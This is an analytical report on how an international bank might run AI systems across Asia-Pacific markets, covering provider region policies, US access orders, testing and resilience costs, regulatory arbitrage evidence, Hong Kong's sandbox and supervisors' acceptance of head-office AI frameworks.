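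It is less clear why Goldman kept ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't support Hong Kong either, and its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that using or offering its services from an unsupported place may get an account blocked. Goldman may buy OpenAI's models through a cloud company with its own terms, or its contract may be worded differently. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* reports only that the decision did not extend to contracts with other vendors.

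### What the providers' terms now cover

Anthropic's commercial terms bind a business customer and its users to a policy on supported regions. A new version took effect on 12 November 2026. It excludes three groups, according to 森焱 (2026), in *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制*, a report on a Hong Kong technology site:

- anyone who is physically in an unsupported place, even if they work there for a company from a supported one
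- companies with their registration or head office in an unsupported place, along with their staff and users anywhere
- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported places hold a majority or control, again with their staff and users anywhere.

The policy also applies when a firm buys Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller, so the London bank cannot avoid it by changing how it buys. Who loses access depends on whether the bank's Hong Kong office is a branch or a subsidiary. If it is a branch of the London company, the staff in Hong Kong lose access. If it is a Hong Kong company with its own branch in Singapore, the staff in Singapore appear to lose access too, although Anthropic supports Singapore. The policy leaves open whether a Singapore banker can use Claude on a two-day trip to Hong Kong.

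The ban predates November. Anthropic had already excluded companies under majority ownership from unsupported regions in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), and it presented most of the November changes as clarifications. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that some Russian outlets had also mistaken November for the start of the ban. For banks, the change was in how generously they could read the terms.

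Other providers set different limits on access. Google opened the Gemini web app to all users in Hong Kong in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Where Google does not offer its Gemini programming interface, it directs developers to its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Anthropic's policy blocks this kind of route. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude those subsidiaries.

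The separate Hong Kong system is therefore partly a choice. The London bank could build the assistant on Gemini in every market except mainland China and run two systems instead of three. It would do this only if Gemini were good enough for the other offices, or if the cost of running an extra model outweighed the difference in quality. A group that prefers Claude for software engineering might reasonably keep Hong Kong separate.

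### AI rules, American restrictions and contracts

Three kinds of decision can lead a bank to run different models in different places, and the bank's remedy differs for each, though people tend to blame AI regulation.

| | AI and data rules in Asia | US government restrictions | AI providers' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Authorities such as China's CAC and South Korea's FSC | The US Commerce Department | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others |
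| What the decision turns on | Where the firm offers the service, where data goes and how networks connect | The destination, the customer and, in June 2026, the user's nationality | The user's location and, at Anthropic, the company's head office and ownership |
| Example | Model filing in China | The order on Anthropic's newest models | Goldman's removal of Claude in Hong Kong |
| What a bank can do | Complete the filing, get the exemption or use a local model | Use a model that the order does not cover | Use another provider |

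The clearest American case began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), to comply the company had to switch off both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. The company has since released newer models in the same line for general use.

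Anthropic responded to that order by withdrawing the models everywhere, so it caused no fragmentation. But a provider that could tell users apart by nationality might have kept serving Americans. The London bank would then have had to know which of its staff were American citizens before letting them use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Two colleagues in the same Singapore office could end up with different models, a finer split than any Asian rule has caused.

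Semafor attributed JPMorgan's decision in Hong Kong to pressure from both the US government and Anthropic, but the details fit Anthropic's terms better than the US order. The order covered two models and every foreign national in the world, while JPMorgan removed all Claude models in Hong Kong alone. Goldman had acted at least six weeks before the order was issued. US law does not explain Anthropic's ownership rule either. Existing controls apply to particular entities and places, and The News International reported that the sales to the Chinese groups' Singapore subsidiaries broke no US law.

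Still, politics influences the contracts. Anthropic's stated reasons for its ownership rule included national security and the fear that Chinese companies would use its models for distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). In mainland China, regulation, contracts and politics all restrict which models firms can use. If the CAC dropped model filing, the London bank still could not use Claude in Shanghai. Hong Kong has no model filing, so a missing model there is more likely to reflect a provider's decision.

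In November 2026, State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) reported internal guidance that reserves AI coding agents for engineers. That restriction depends on a person's job rather than their location, so it doesn't add to the evidence on Hong Kong.

### Phones and cars with a different model in China

Device and car makers offer the most visible examples of separate systems. The arrangements they have announced since 2024 follow one pattern.

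| Company | Mainland China | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Baidu's Ernie, on the Galaxy S24 phones of January 2024 | Google's Gemini |
| Apple | Alibaba's AI, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT as an option, and Google's Gemini as a basis for Apple's own models under a deal of January 2026 |
| Tesla | DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, in voice assistant terms of August 2025 | Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, first in American cars in July 2025 |
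| BMW | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, under plans of March and April 2025 | Amazon's Alexa technology |

Tesla's case is the most telling because Musk also runs xAI and has a strong commercial reason to put Grok in every car. Tesla still turned to two Chinese suppliers, which suggests that the obstacle in China is hard to remove.

All four companies in the table have one arrangement for mainland China and another for most of the world, which is a narrower claim than the table is often used to support. None of these examples shows a company using one model in Singapore, a second in Japan and a third in Australia to satisfy AI rules. Phone and car makers also find the split easier than a bank would. They already sell Chinese customers products with different maps, app stores and online services, and a driver in Shanghai does not expect the car to have access to an account in London.

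### What separate systems cost in safety

The first drawback of separate systems is the extra testing. Suppose the London bank checks each new version of its assistant with 2,000 test conversations, and a reviewer needs three minutes to mark each one. That takes 100 hours per version, or 400 hours a year if the supplier updates the model four times a year. With a second model for Hong Kong and a third for mainland China, each on a similar schedule, the total is 1,200 hours a year. The bank can reuse the questions but not the results, because one model's correct answer to a question about overdraft fees doesn't guarantee that another model will answer it correctly.

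Instructions don't transfer reliably between models either. The bank might write a paragraph telling the assistant to refuse requests for investment advice, and refine it until the model in Singapore refuses nearly every time. Another model may follow the same paragraph too loosely and recommend a bond fund, or too strictly and refuse to explain what a bond is. In Hong Kong, where the SFC expects a person to check such advice first, recommending the fund is the more serious error. Engineers would have to retune the instructions for each model and after each update.

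Safeguards also come from the supplier. Anthropic said in June that it required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get around the model's protections. A different supplier in Hong Kong may keep data for less time or watch for different attacks. When someone in Sydney finds a phrase that makes the assistant reveal another customer's balance, the security team has to test it on every model, and a filter that blocks it on one may miss a variant that works on another. Until every office's model has been tested and fixed, customers in some markets have weaker protection.

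Smaller teams make each of these tasks harder. A bank might have 30 people testing AI in London and four in Shanghai. While both offices use the same model, the four can rely on what the 30 have learned about it. Once Shanghai has its own model, the four have to find its weaknesses largely alone, and China's data export rules limit which conversations they can show colleagues in London. If two of the four leave, the bank may have nobody who knows why the Chinese assistant refuses certain questions.

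The businessman Chan (2026) observed in *Hong Kong must wake up to the cold hard geopolitics of AI* that tools that are routine elsewhere can disappear overnight. This creates another risk, because some staff who lose an approved tool will be tempted to use a personal account on their own phone, where the bank has no log and no control over what customer data they paste in. A bank that removes a model should therefore offer a substitute the same day. Goldman's Hong Kong staff still had Gemini and ChatGPT, which probably reduced this temptation.

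### Whether variety protects a bank

Running separate systems can also be safer. If every office uses one model, a single fault, new attack or government order can affect them all at once. When Anthropic received the June order, it disabled the models for all customers. A bank that had built its assistant on Fable 5 in six markets would have lost it in all six, whereas a bank that used Gemini in Hong Kong would have kept its assistant running there. KPMG has warned about the same danger where dozens of products depend on the same few models.

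To estimate how much the defence helps, suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time and models fail independently.

| Arrangement | All six markets down together | At least one market down | Any given market down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all six markets | 3.7 days a year | 3.7 days a year | 3.7 days a year |
| A different model in each market | Almost never | About 21 days a year | 3.7 days a year |
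| One main model and one tested substitute for all six | 53 minutes a year | 53 minutes a year | 53 minutes a year |

Using different models in different countries makes a group-wide failure very unlikely, which matters to the home supervisor and for the bank's survival. But a customer in Sydney waits just as long as before, and at least one of the bank's offices is in trouble nearly six times as often. The customer benefits only if the bank has a second, already tested model that can take over in Sydney. OKX's plan to send Hong Kong requests to other models is an example.

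Using different models helps most when they can replace each other, but the restrictions that cause fragmentation often prevent that. Claude cannot replace a failed model in Hong Kong, and a foreign model without a filing cannot lawfully replace the one that serves the public in Shanghai. The bank could use a Chinese model as a reserve in Sydney if its Australian managers were comfortable with the supplier.

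The assumption that the models are independent is also generous. Two models may run on the same cloud company's computers, or make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. If one company trained its model by distillation from another's, the two may share weaknesses. Using models from different suppliers protects better against a contract dispute or government order, which usually affects one supplier, than against a new way of phrasing an attack, which may work on most models.

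### One process for several models

Supporters of levelling up reasonably reply that a bank can run three models under one governance process, with one inventory, one method of rating harm and one committee that approves each use. The common controls described in the previous section do not require a single model.

The Hong Kong cases support this reply more than they first appear to. Goldman's bankers reached Claude through a central platform, and JPMorgan's staff chose from a list of approved models. A bank with such a list can keep one approval process and vary the approved models by the user's location. It can then remove Claude in one city by changing settings, and head office has a record of who lost access and when. The two banks varied the choice of model by location, but nothing in the reports suggests that they split their governance.

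Different systems do strain a common process in two places, the first of which is evidence. The London committee cannot simply call up Chinese customers' conversations to see how the local model behaves. It can send the Shanghai team a test set about invented customers, and the team can run it and send back the scores and sample answers, which contain no real person's data. This catches only the faults that someone in London thought to test for, so the Shanghai team has to turn the strange questions that real customers ask into invented examples and add them to the set.

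A firm must also decide what to do when test results differ between countries. Suppose a banking group requires its assistant to answer questions about fees correctly in 98% of tests. The global model scores 99%, and the model available for mainland China scores 94%. The group's common process finds the gap, but no committee can close it by approving a policy. The bank could lower the pass mark for China, but it would then no longer have one standard. It could add staff to check answers about fees before customers see them, or limit the Chinese assistant to subjects on which it passes, such as opening hours and mortgage documents. Customers in Shanghai would then have an assistant that does less than the one in Singapore, under the same policy and pass mark.

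## The case that firms shift or withhold AI to avoid strict rules

A firm can also respond to a strict rule by keeping its AI outside the rule's scope. Suppose the London bank expects a feature that gives investment advice to earn US$3 million a year in each of its six markets. Hong Kong's SFC expects a person to check such advice before the client sees it, and checking would cost US$4 million a year per market. If the bank levels up and checks the advice in all six markets, it loses US$6 million a year. It earns US$14 million if it checks only in Hong Kong, and US$15 million if it doesn't offer the feature there.

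On this view, ordinary budgeting leads managers to arbitrage even when they have no bad intentions. Arbitrage is also easier with AI than with most products, because software is far cheaper to move than a factory and outsiders rarely see what a model does inside a firm. Lancieri and two co-authors argued in *AI regulation* (2025) that governments competing to lead in AI will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, as will companies. If countries keep different rules, firms can shop among them or must build several versions of their products.

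### The forms arbitrage can take

The simplest way for a firm to avoid strict rules is to choose where it builds or launches first. The bank could launch its assistant in Japan, whose AI statute has no fines, and enter stricter markets later. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies that operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. The bank's intermediary might be a local firm that offers the assistant under its own name.

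The bank can also choose which company in the group uses the AI. The SFC's circular covers licensed firms, so the group might have an unlicensed technology company publish AI-written market commentary. This works only if the commentary does not include investment advice, since advising clients on investments in Hong Kong generally requires a licence.

Reclassifying a use is easier, because the bank only has to change an entry in its AI inventory. MAS's draft set lighter expectations for firms that had not integrated AI into their business processes, so a bank could call a tool a trial for two years while loan officers use it on every loan file. In South Korea, the bank could say its model only advises the officer and does not assess the loan.

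Companies that buy AI from a vendor sometimes face a lighter rule, as the authorities intended. China, for example, has a shorter procedure for companies that use an already filed model. In Singapore and Australia, a bank stays responsible for what it buys, so buying software reduces its duties only if nobody notices that the software contains AI.

A bank can hold a product back from a strict market, or hurry to launch it before a rule takes full effect, for instance during South Korea's grace period on fines. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a firm that cannot predict its legal liability may rationally delay AI that works well.

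### What banks did before AI

The best measurements of regulatory arbitrage come from lending. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied the foreign claims (loans, securities and other assets) of banks from 26 home countries on 120 other countries between 1996 and 2007. They scored each country's rules from surveys of its regulators and controlled for factors such as income, distance, language and legal institutions.

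Claims grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in countries with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than in countries with the most. That is a large effect, given average growth of 2.89%, but countries with similar rules would differ much less.

Houston and colleagues also found that money moved away from countries with strong supervisors. When a host country's supervisory power was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between countries), growth in claims was 1.15 points lower. This matters for AI because much of the pressure on banks in Asia-Pacific comes from supervisors' powers rather than statutes.

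The economists then looked at where 301 large banks had subsidiaries. A subsidiary answers mainly to regulators in its host country, so a banking group with a strict home regulator has the most to gain from opening one abroad. A one-standard-deviation increase in restrictions at home raised the likelihood of a foreign subsidiary by about 6% to 10%, and the same increase in the host country lowered it by about 4% to 8%.

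These results do not prove that rules caused the movement, since governments may also change their rules in response to capital flows. Houston and colleagues addressed this by using factors such as latitude and ethnic diversity, which help predict a country's bank rules and which they assumed have no direct effect on bank flows. The results held, but that assumption is debatable.

Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, examined how banks behave abroad when their home rules are tight. A bank might be as cautious abroad as it is at home, as supporters of levelling up would expect, or it might take risks abroad that it cannot take at home. The published version covers 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where foreign banks dominated banking in many towns.

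They compared towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, they could compare a town where a Belgian bank's subsidiary dominated with one where an Austrian bank's did. Both towns were under the same Czech rules, so differences in lending could reflect the rules in the banks' home countries. They measured risk by whether banks lent to firms without audited accounts.

Ongena and colleagues found that an unaudited firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused credit in a town whose dominant banks faced tight restrictions on their activities at home (the 75th percentile) than in one whose banks faced loose restrictions (the 25th). Audited firms were treated the same in both. The link was weaker for capital requirements, and the effects were stronger when the home supervisor was less efficient. The researchers could not see which bank had refused which firm, so they inferred it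 from the branches in each town.

But the economists also found that banks lent more carefully abroad when home rules protected them from competition. They suggest that home rules push banks towards foreign risk when the rules reduce profits at home, whereas protection from competition raises profits.

If the same is true of AI, firms' incentive to move business elsewhere depends on how much a rule costs them. Requiring an extra field in an inventory would move very little business, but a duty to check every answer before a customer sees it could remove most of the saving from using AI.

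The comparison with lending has limits. A Belgian bank can lend in Prague instead of Brussels, but the London bank cannot serve a family in Seoul under Japanese rules. The restrictions in these studies could also close off whole lines of business, such as insurance or property, while most AI expectations only add work. Both studies use data from before most of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

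Houston and colleagues found that lax rules attracted much more money when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well, which describes Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Australia. Lax rules alone attracted little. A bank looking for lighter rules will therefore probably choose among reputable centres, where the differences in AI rules are modest.

Not all such movement is harmful. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, described research with Andrew Karolyi on how differences in bank rules influence foreign takeovers. Karolyi concluded that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern. For instance, a bank from a strict country may bring better controls to a foreign bank it buys.

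### Launches that companies delayed or withheld

The best direct evidence on AI comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or never released 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

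The GovAI researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, and found that data protection law was the biggest obstacle. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although most of their data predates the Act's obligations. Euronews (2026) reported that companies often also blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. A company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it for a late launch, so the researchers' attribution deserves more weight than the companies' statements.

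The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the obstacles appeared greater in the EU, which the researchers attributed to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. The comparison is useful for Asia, where a supervisor who answers questions quickly may matter more to the London bank than lenient rules.

The delays also affect a bank less than one would expect from the percentages. Anthropic launched the web app for Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after its US launch, but offered the programming interface in both markets at the same time. A bank that builds its own assistant uses the interface, so it would not have had to wait. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from either market.

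The report does not cover any Asian market, and the Korean evidence consists mostly of predictions. In December 2025, a month before the AI Basic Act took effect, an industry official said in The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) that strict rules would encourage companies to launch abroad first. The article also cited a survey of 101 Korean AI startups, 98% of which had no system for complying. *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog, cited an unnamed executive at a global platform who said the law could delay launches in South Korea. Tech Policy Press' *South Korea may regret being first with new AI law* predicted delays while the ministry confirms whether a system is high-impact.

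More than ten months after the Act took effect, it is hard to name a product that a company kept out of South Korea because of it. This may be partly because the Act contains little to avoid. IAPP called the framework "largely an empty shell" and expected privacy law to provide the real oversight. According to Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, an expert at an industry group even saw a growing tendency among startups to treat their technology as high-impact in advance, so that the Act would not ruin their business later.

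The Korea Times reported that more Korean startups were considering Japan, and industry watchers cited regulation as one reason. But Korean AI companies were already moving there in 2024 for commercial reasons. Asia Business Daily's *Providing Services to Toyota and Nippon Steel* explained that Japan's market is large and companies there commonly buy AI as online software, while South Korea's conglomerates tend to build their own. The AI Basic Act also still applies to a startup that moves to Tokyo if it serves Korean users.

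China's filing rules and suppliers' terms largely explain why foreign models are absent from mainland China and why Claude is absent from Goldman Sachs's Hong Kong office, so these cases are weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage.

There is very little direct evidence that banks shift or withhold AI to avoid strict rules. No study appears to compare when banks launched the same AI product in these six markets, or to relate the location of their AI teams to the strictness of local rules. Avoidance could still go unseen, because firms rarely announce that they avoided a rule and a misclassified tool leaves no public trace.

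Withholding a product also has different consequences from launching one with weaker checks. If the London bank keeps its investment feature out of Hong Kong, it complies with the SFC's expectations, and clients there lose a service but face no risk from the feature. Clients are in more danger when a bank sells the feature unchecked in five other markets because supervisors there expect less.

### Competition between Hong Kong and Singapore

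Hong Kong and Singapore are the governments most likely to compete by loosening AI rules, because both are international financial centres with low taxes and a bank can run a regional AI team from either. *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services* (Cheng, 2026) reported in October that both were attracting AI investment while advancing their regulatory frameworks. MAS and the HKMA also both added expectations in the same month, which makes a race to the bottom unlikely.

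Competition may still keep those expectations mild. Both authorities chose guidance without direct penalties, and MAS gave firms more time to meet its guidance than it first proposed. Neither fact shows that MAS was responding to competition from Hong Kong, since banks everywhere ask for more time.

In August 2026 four Hong Kong regulators announced the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++, a scheme for testing AI in finance. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* reports 36 use cases from 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, chosen from nearly 100 proposals. The previous cohort, announced ten months earlier, had 27 use cases from 20 banks and 14 technology partners (HKMA, 2025). Eddie Yue, who heads the HKMA, said the Sandbox++ would strengthen Hong Kong's position as an international financial centre.

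The scheme grew partly because it now covers more kinds of firm. In March, the regulators' *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) invited securities firms, insurers, pension trustees and electronic wallet companies as well as banks. MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) includes Bank of East Asia, AXA's Hong Kong insurer and the Hong Kong branch of China Minsheng Bank. The new trials focus on agentic AI in processes such as customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims.

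Firms in the sandbox run supervised trials but get no exemption from any requirement, according to the Insurance Authority's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox++* (2026). They receive free use of a supercomputing centre, technical help and early feedback from supervisors. In return they report on their progress and submit a final report. The trials generally last six to eight months, including preparation, and are not meant for large-scale deployment. Admission is not an endorsement, and a firm must follow the normal procedures to launch the product afterwards. The regulators give priority to projects that test a wide range of safeguards.

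Other schemes do relax requirements. The HKMA wanted its earlier Fintech Supervisory Sandbox to offer "greater flexibility" so that banks could run live tests before a formal launch, according to WatersTechnology's *Hong Kong Government Sets Up Fintech Sandbox*. South Korea's temporary exemptions from network separation go further.

Even without exemptions, the GenA.I. sandbox could draw projects to Hong Kong. Suppose the London bank can test an AI agent for payments in either city. In Hong Kong it would get free computing and learn what examiners worry about before spending millions on the product. The bank would gain a subsidy and more certainty without avoiding any rule.

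Supervisors may also issue more guidance based on what they learn from the trials. Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reported in September that the SFC was considering further guidance on agentic AI. The HKMA is also working with British, Saudi and international partners on a toolkit for judging whether an AI use is reliable.

### What changes when the engineers move

The main objection to the arbitrage account is that regulators supervise a firm where it is licensed and has customers, largely regardless of where its engineers work. If the London bank moves its AI team from Sydney to Tokyo, APRA can still ask the Australian office how it would respond to customers when the assistant fails. The objection is weaker against forms of arbitrage other than moving staff.

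| What the bank does | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the assistant in another country | The duties of each office that offers it | The copyright and privacy law that covers the training data |
| Runs it through an unlicensed company in the group | The licensed office's responsibility for its own services | Direct supervision of the company that runs the AI |
| Calls it a trial or an aid to staff | The harm it could do to customers | The controls, until an examiner disagrees |
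| Buys it from a vendor | The bank's responsibility for the service | The procedure in China, and how much the bank can see |
| Launches late in a strict market | The rules that apply from launch | How long customers there go without the service |

The first row matters more to AI developers than to banks. Japan and Singapore let companies copy protected works for data analysis under certain conditions, while Australia has no such exception. A developer therefore has a legal reason to train a large model in Tokyo rather than Sydney. The London bank buys its model, so it gains little from these exceptions.

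The reply does not work against misclassification, because a bank can mislabel a tool without moving anything. A supervisor can catch this only by comparing the inventory with what staff do. If a tool is listed as a trial but usage logs record 900 loan officers using it every day, the label is wrong. Wholesale business can also move, since a large client can often agree to book its trades in another centre.

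A firm may move its AI work for reasons unrelated to AI rules. The standard company tax rate is 17% in Singapore, 16.5% in Hong Kong and 30% for large companies in Australia. A regional AI centre with US$10 million of taxable profit would save about US$1.3 million a year by moving from Sydney to Singapore, even if the two countries had identical AI rules. Singapore also has the broadest AI guidelines in the region, so this move would be the opposite of what we would expect from regulatory arbitrage. The tax difference between Singapore and Hong Kong is tiny, so the supply of engineers, their languages and the models they can use probably matter more there.

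A researcher could separate arbitrage from these motives by comparing two products from one bank, only one of which falls under the strict rule. Suppose the London bank launches its assistant for questions about fees in Hong Kong and Singapore on the same day, but launches the investment feature in Hong Kong nine months after Singapore. The SFC's expectation that a person checks advice would then be a likely cause of the delay. If both products reach Hong Kong nine months late, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as testing in Cantonese or a supplier's terms.

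## Whether supervisors accept a framework run from head office

A group can hold every office to one standard only if the supervisors in each country accept work done elsewhere. Suppose the London bank's group framework consists of its AI policies, a London committee that approves each use of AI, a London team that tests it, and one inventory for all offices. If every host supervisor insisted on a local committee, local tests, and a local inventory, the bank would have six frameworks with similar wording, and levelling up would save much less.

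Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia all let a local office use its group's policies and services, within limits. The limits mostly concern people, because each authority wants to be able to question someone who understands the AI and has the power to change it.

### What firms asked Singapore to accept

The best evidence comes from the consultation on Singapore's AI guidelines. ASIFMA and the Investment Company Institute (2026), an American trade association for investment funds, both responded to MAS on 30 January 2026. Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says* reports that the institute called the draft "detailed and relatively prescriptive".

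ASIFMA mainly asked MAS to confirm that firms may rely on a parent company's framework. The consultation paper already contemplated this, but ASIFMA wanted MAS to say expressly that global boards, senior committees and regional forums could meet its expectations. It accepted that these firms should have to demonstrate "appropriate local adaptation". For example, if a London committee approved an AI assistant after tests in English, the Singapore office might add tests in Mandarin, Malay and Tamil.

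ASIFMA therefore also asked that firms be able to keep the AI inventory at global or regional level and to appoint a regional executive as the senior officer responsible for AI risk, even if that person worked outside Singapore.

MAS had proposed requiring a dedicated committee, drawn from several departments, at any firm whose overall exposure to AI risk was material. ASIFMA also opposed this, replying that most firms already had risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the job. A Singapore committee that duplicates a global one may also give a weaker review if the people who know the model best sit on the global one.

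ASIFMA also asked who counts as "independent parties", a term in the draft's expectations on reviewing and monitoring AI. It asked MAS to confirm that these parties could base their assessment on how a system performs in operation and might not need to revalidate it periodically, and to state that they could be internal teams separate from the people who run the AI. If MAS agreed, the London bank's testing team could do this work for Singapore too.

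Most ASIFMA members also wanted MAS to stop treating complexity as a main factor in rating AI risk. They argued that a simple model can do serious harm to clients while a complex internal tool does little, and that the factor is not useful if every AI agent counts as complex. Ratings made in London under a group framework may therefore not carry over to Singapore.

Suppose head office scores impact and reliance from 1 to 3 each and applies full controls when the total is 5 or more. The Singapore office adds a score for complexity and applies full controls when the total is 7 or more.

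| AI use | Impact | Reliance | Complexity | London total | Singapore total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple credit scorecard | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6, full controls | 7, full controls |
| Agent that sorts payment queries | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4, lighter controls | 7, full controls |

The scorecard gets full controls either way, but the agent gets them only in Singapore. ASIFMA would call that a distortion, because the agent can do no more harm in Singapore than in London. There is still a reasonable case for the stricter result, because staff can check a ten-line scorecard by hand, whereas an agent may fail without anyone noticing for weeks. The same fault can then affect more customers before anyone corrects it.

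### What MAS granted and refused

News reports and policy trackers show how the final guidelines treat some of these requests, but not all. Xinhua's summary of the four key expectations MAS announced does not cover where a committee sits or where a risk officer works. To check those points, a firm has to compare the final wording with the draft.

| Request from ASIFMA | Result |
|---|---|
| Reliance on a parent's framework and committees | The draft allowed it if the framework met MAS's expectations; the announced expectations do not address it |
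| Global or regional inventory | Open; firms need an inventory from October 2027 wherever they keep it |
| Senior risk officer outside Singapore | Open |
| No compulsory new committee | Open; MAS asks for "clear accountabilities" |
| Complexity no longer a main factor | Open |
| Phased start | Granted in part |
| Lighter treatment of AI that suppliers use in their own work | Refused as regards accountability |
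| Checklists and templates | Met in part by the March 2026 handbook |

ASIFMA did better on timing than it might have expected. Its members did not object to the 12 months MAS proposed, provided MAS supplied checklists, toolkits and templates. They also suggested a longer or phased start for areas that might need it, naming the inventory, life-cycle management and third-party governance. MAS allowed two years for life-cycle controls but scheduled the inventory for the first year.

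MAS gave less ground on suppliers. ASIFMA argued that most services will soon contain some AI, and that a bank cannot apply life-cycle controls to a system that runs entirely inside a supplier's business. It wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm procures directly. It also proposed a dialogue on dividing responsibility between firms and suppliers according to what each controls. CNA reported that the final guidelines make firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The word "operate" covers systems that a supplier runs entirely itself. MAS may still accept lighter checks on these systems, but the bank remains responsible for them.

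A Singapore subsidiary that receives an AI assistant from its parent, like a firm that buys one from an outside supplier, did not build the assistant, cannot see all of its code and may learn of updates after they happen. If MAS holds firms responsible for AI from outside companies, it is unlikely to excuse the subsidiary because the AI came from its London head office.

### What "group basis" means

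The final guidelines apply on a group basis, according to Digital Policy Alert. MAS usually applies this phrase to groups headquartered in Singapore. DBS, for instance, would have to follow the guidelines in its overseas branches and subsidiaries as well as in its Singapore business. The phrase does not by itself allow a foreign group to use its own framework in Singapore. The draft allowed that in a separate statement, for both branches and subsidiaries.

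Both rules can apply to the same office. When DBS runs an AI system in Hong Kong, MAS expects the office to follow the group's standard, while the HKMA expects it to follow the HKMA's guidance. DBS can satisfy both by applying whichever is stricter. At the London bank's Singapore branch, by contrast, MAS judges a framework that it did not shape and that another supervisor oversees.

The reports do not specify what such a branch has to show under the final text. MAS's treatment of outsourcing is a good indication. Its 2016 outsourcing guidelines, since replaced by newer texts, covered services that a firm received from its own head office. For these services, a firm could meet MAS's expectations through group-wide policies, but MAS expected it to show on request how its board and senior management oversaw the risk across the group.

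Applied to AI, that approach would have the London bank's Singapore branch produce, for any system an examiner picks:

- the group's rating of the system, with a reason that takes Singapore customers into account
- test results that cover how people in Singapore use it
- a record of the committee's decision, and of anything the branch asked the committee to change
- the name of the manager in Singapore who accepted the system and can limit or stop it.

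Only the last item requires much work from the branch. Staff in London can supply the other records if they know that Singapore may ask for them, but a committee that records its approval of a tool for 40 countries in one line of minutes will have nothing useful to send.

### Hong Kong, Australia, Japan and South Korea

None of the other four authorities has a well-known rule that forbids an office from using a model its head office built or tested. They differ in how they treat the relationship between an office and its head office.

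The HKMA treats a framework run from head office as a form of outsourcing. Its outsourcing policy covers services from other parts of the same group, including an overseas head office. The bank should keep up-to-date records on its premises for inspection, and data it retrieves from the provider should be accurate and available in Hong Kong in good time. A global inventory in London is compatible with this if staff in Hong Kong can open it. The bank would have trouble meeting the policy if only engineers in London could retrieve the assistant's test results and they took three weeks to do so.

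ASIFMA cited Hong Kong as an example when it asked MAS to rate AI by overall risk rather than fixed categories. The comparison is fair for banks but less apt for securities firms, because the SFC has classed AI-generated investment advice as high-risk whatever rating a firm's head office gives it.

Australia has the most explicit rules. Under APRA's governance standard, CPS 510, a locally incorporated bank or insurer may use group policies and functions if its own board approves them and ensures that they take account of the local business. A foreign bank's branch has no board, so the bank must nominate a senior officer outside Australia to oversee the branch with authority delegated by the parent's board.

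Under APRA's operational risk standard, CPS 230, service providers can include companies in the same group. If the Sydney subsidiary depends on a London affiliate to run the assistant, and the assistant handles most customer enquiries, the affiliate may belong in the register of material providers that the subsidiary sends to APRA. The subsidiary then needs a formal agreement with the affiliate and a plan in case the affiliate fails.

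Japan's FSA relies more on discussion with firms. Its discussion paper on AI sets no test for frameworks run from abroad. Its model risk principles call for independent validation, but it wrote them mainly for systemically important banks. A typical foreign branch in Tokyo therefore has no written guidance on how much of its head office's validation the FSA will accept. The branch would do well to explain its arrangements to the FSA before an inspection.

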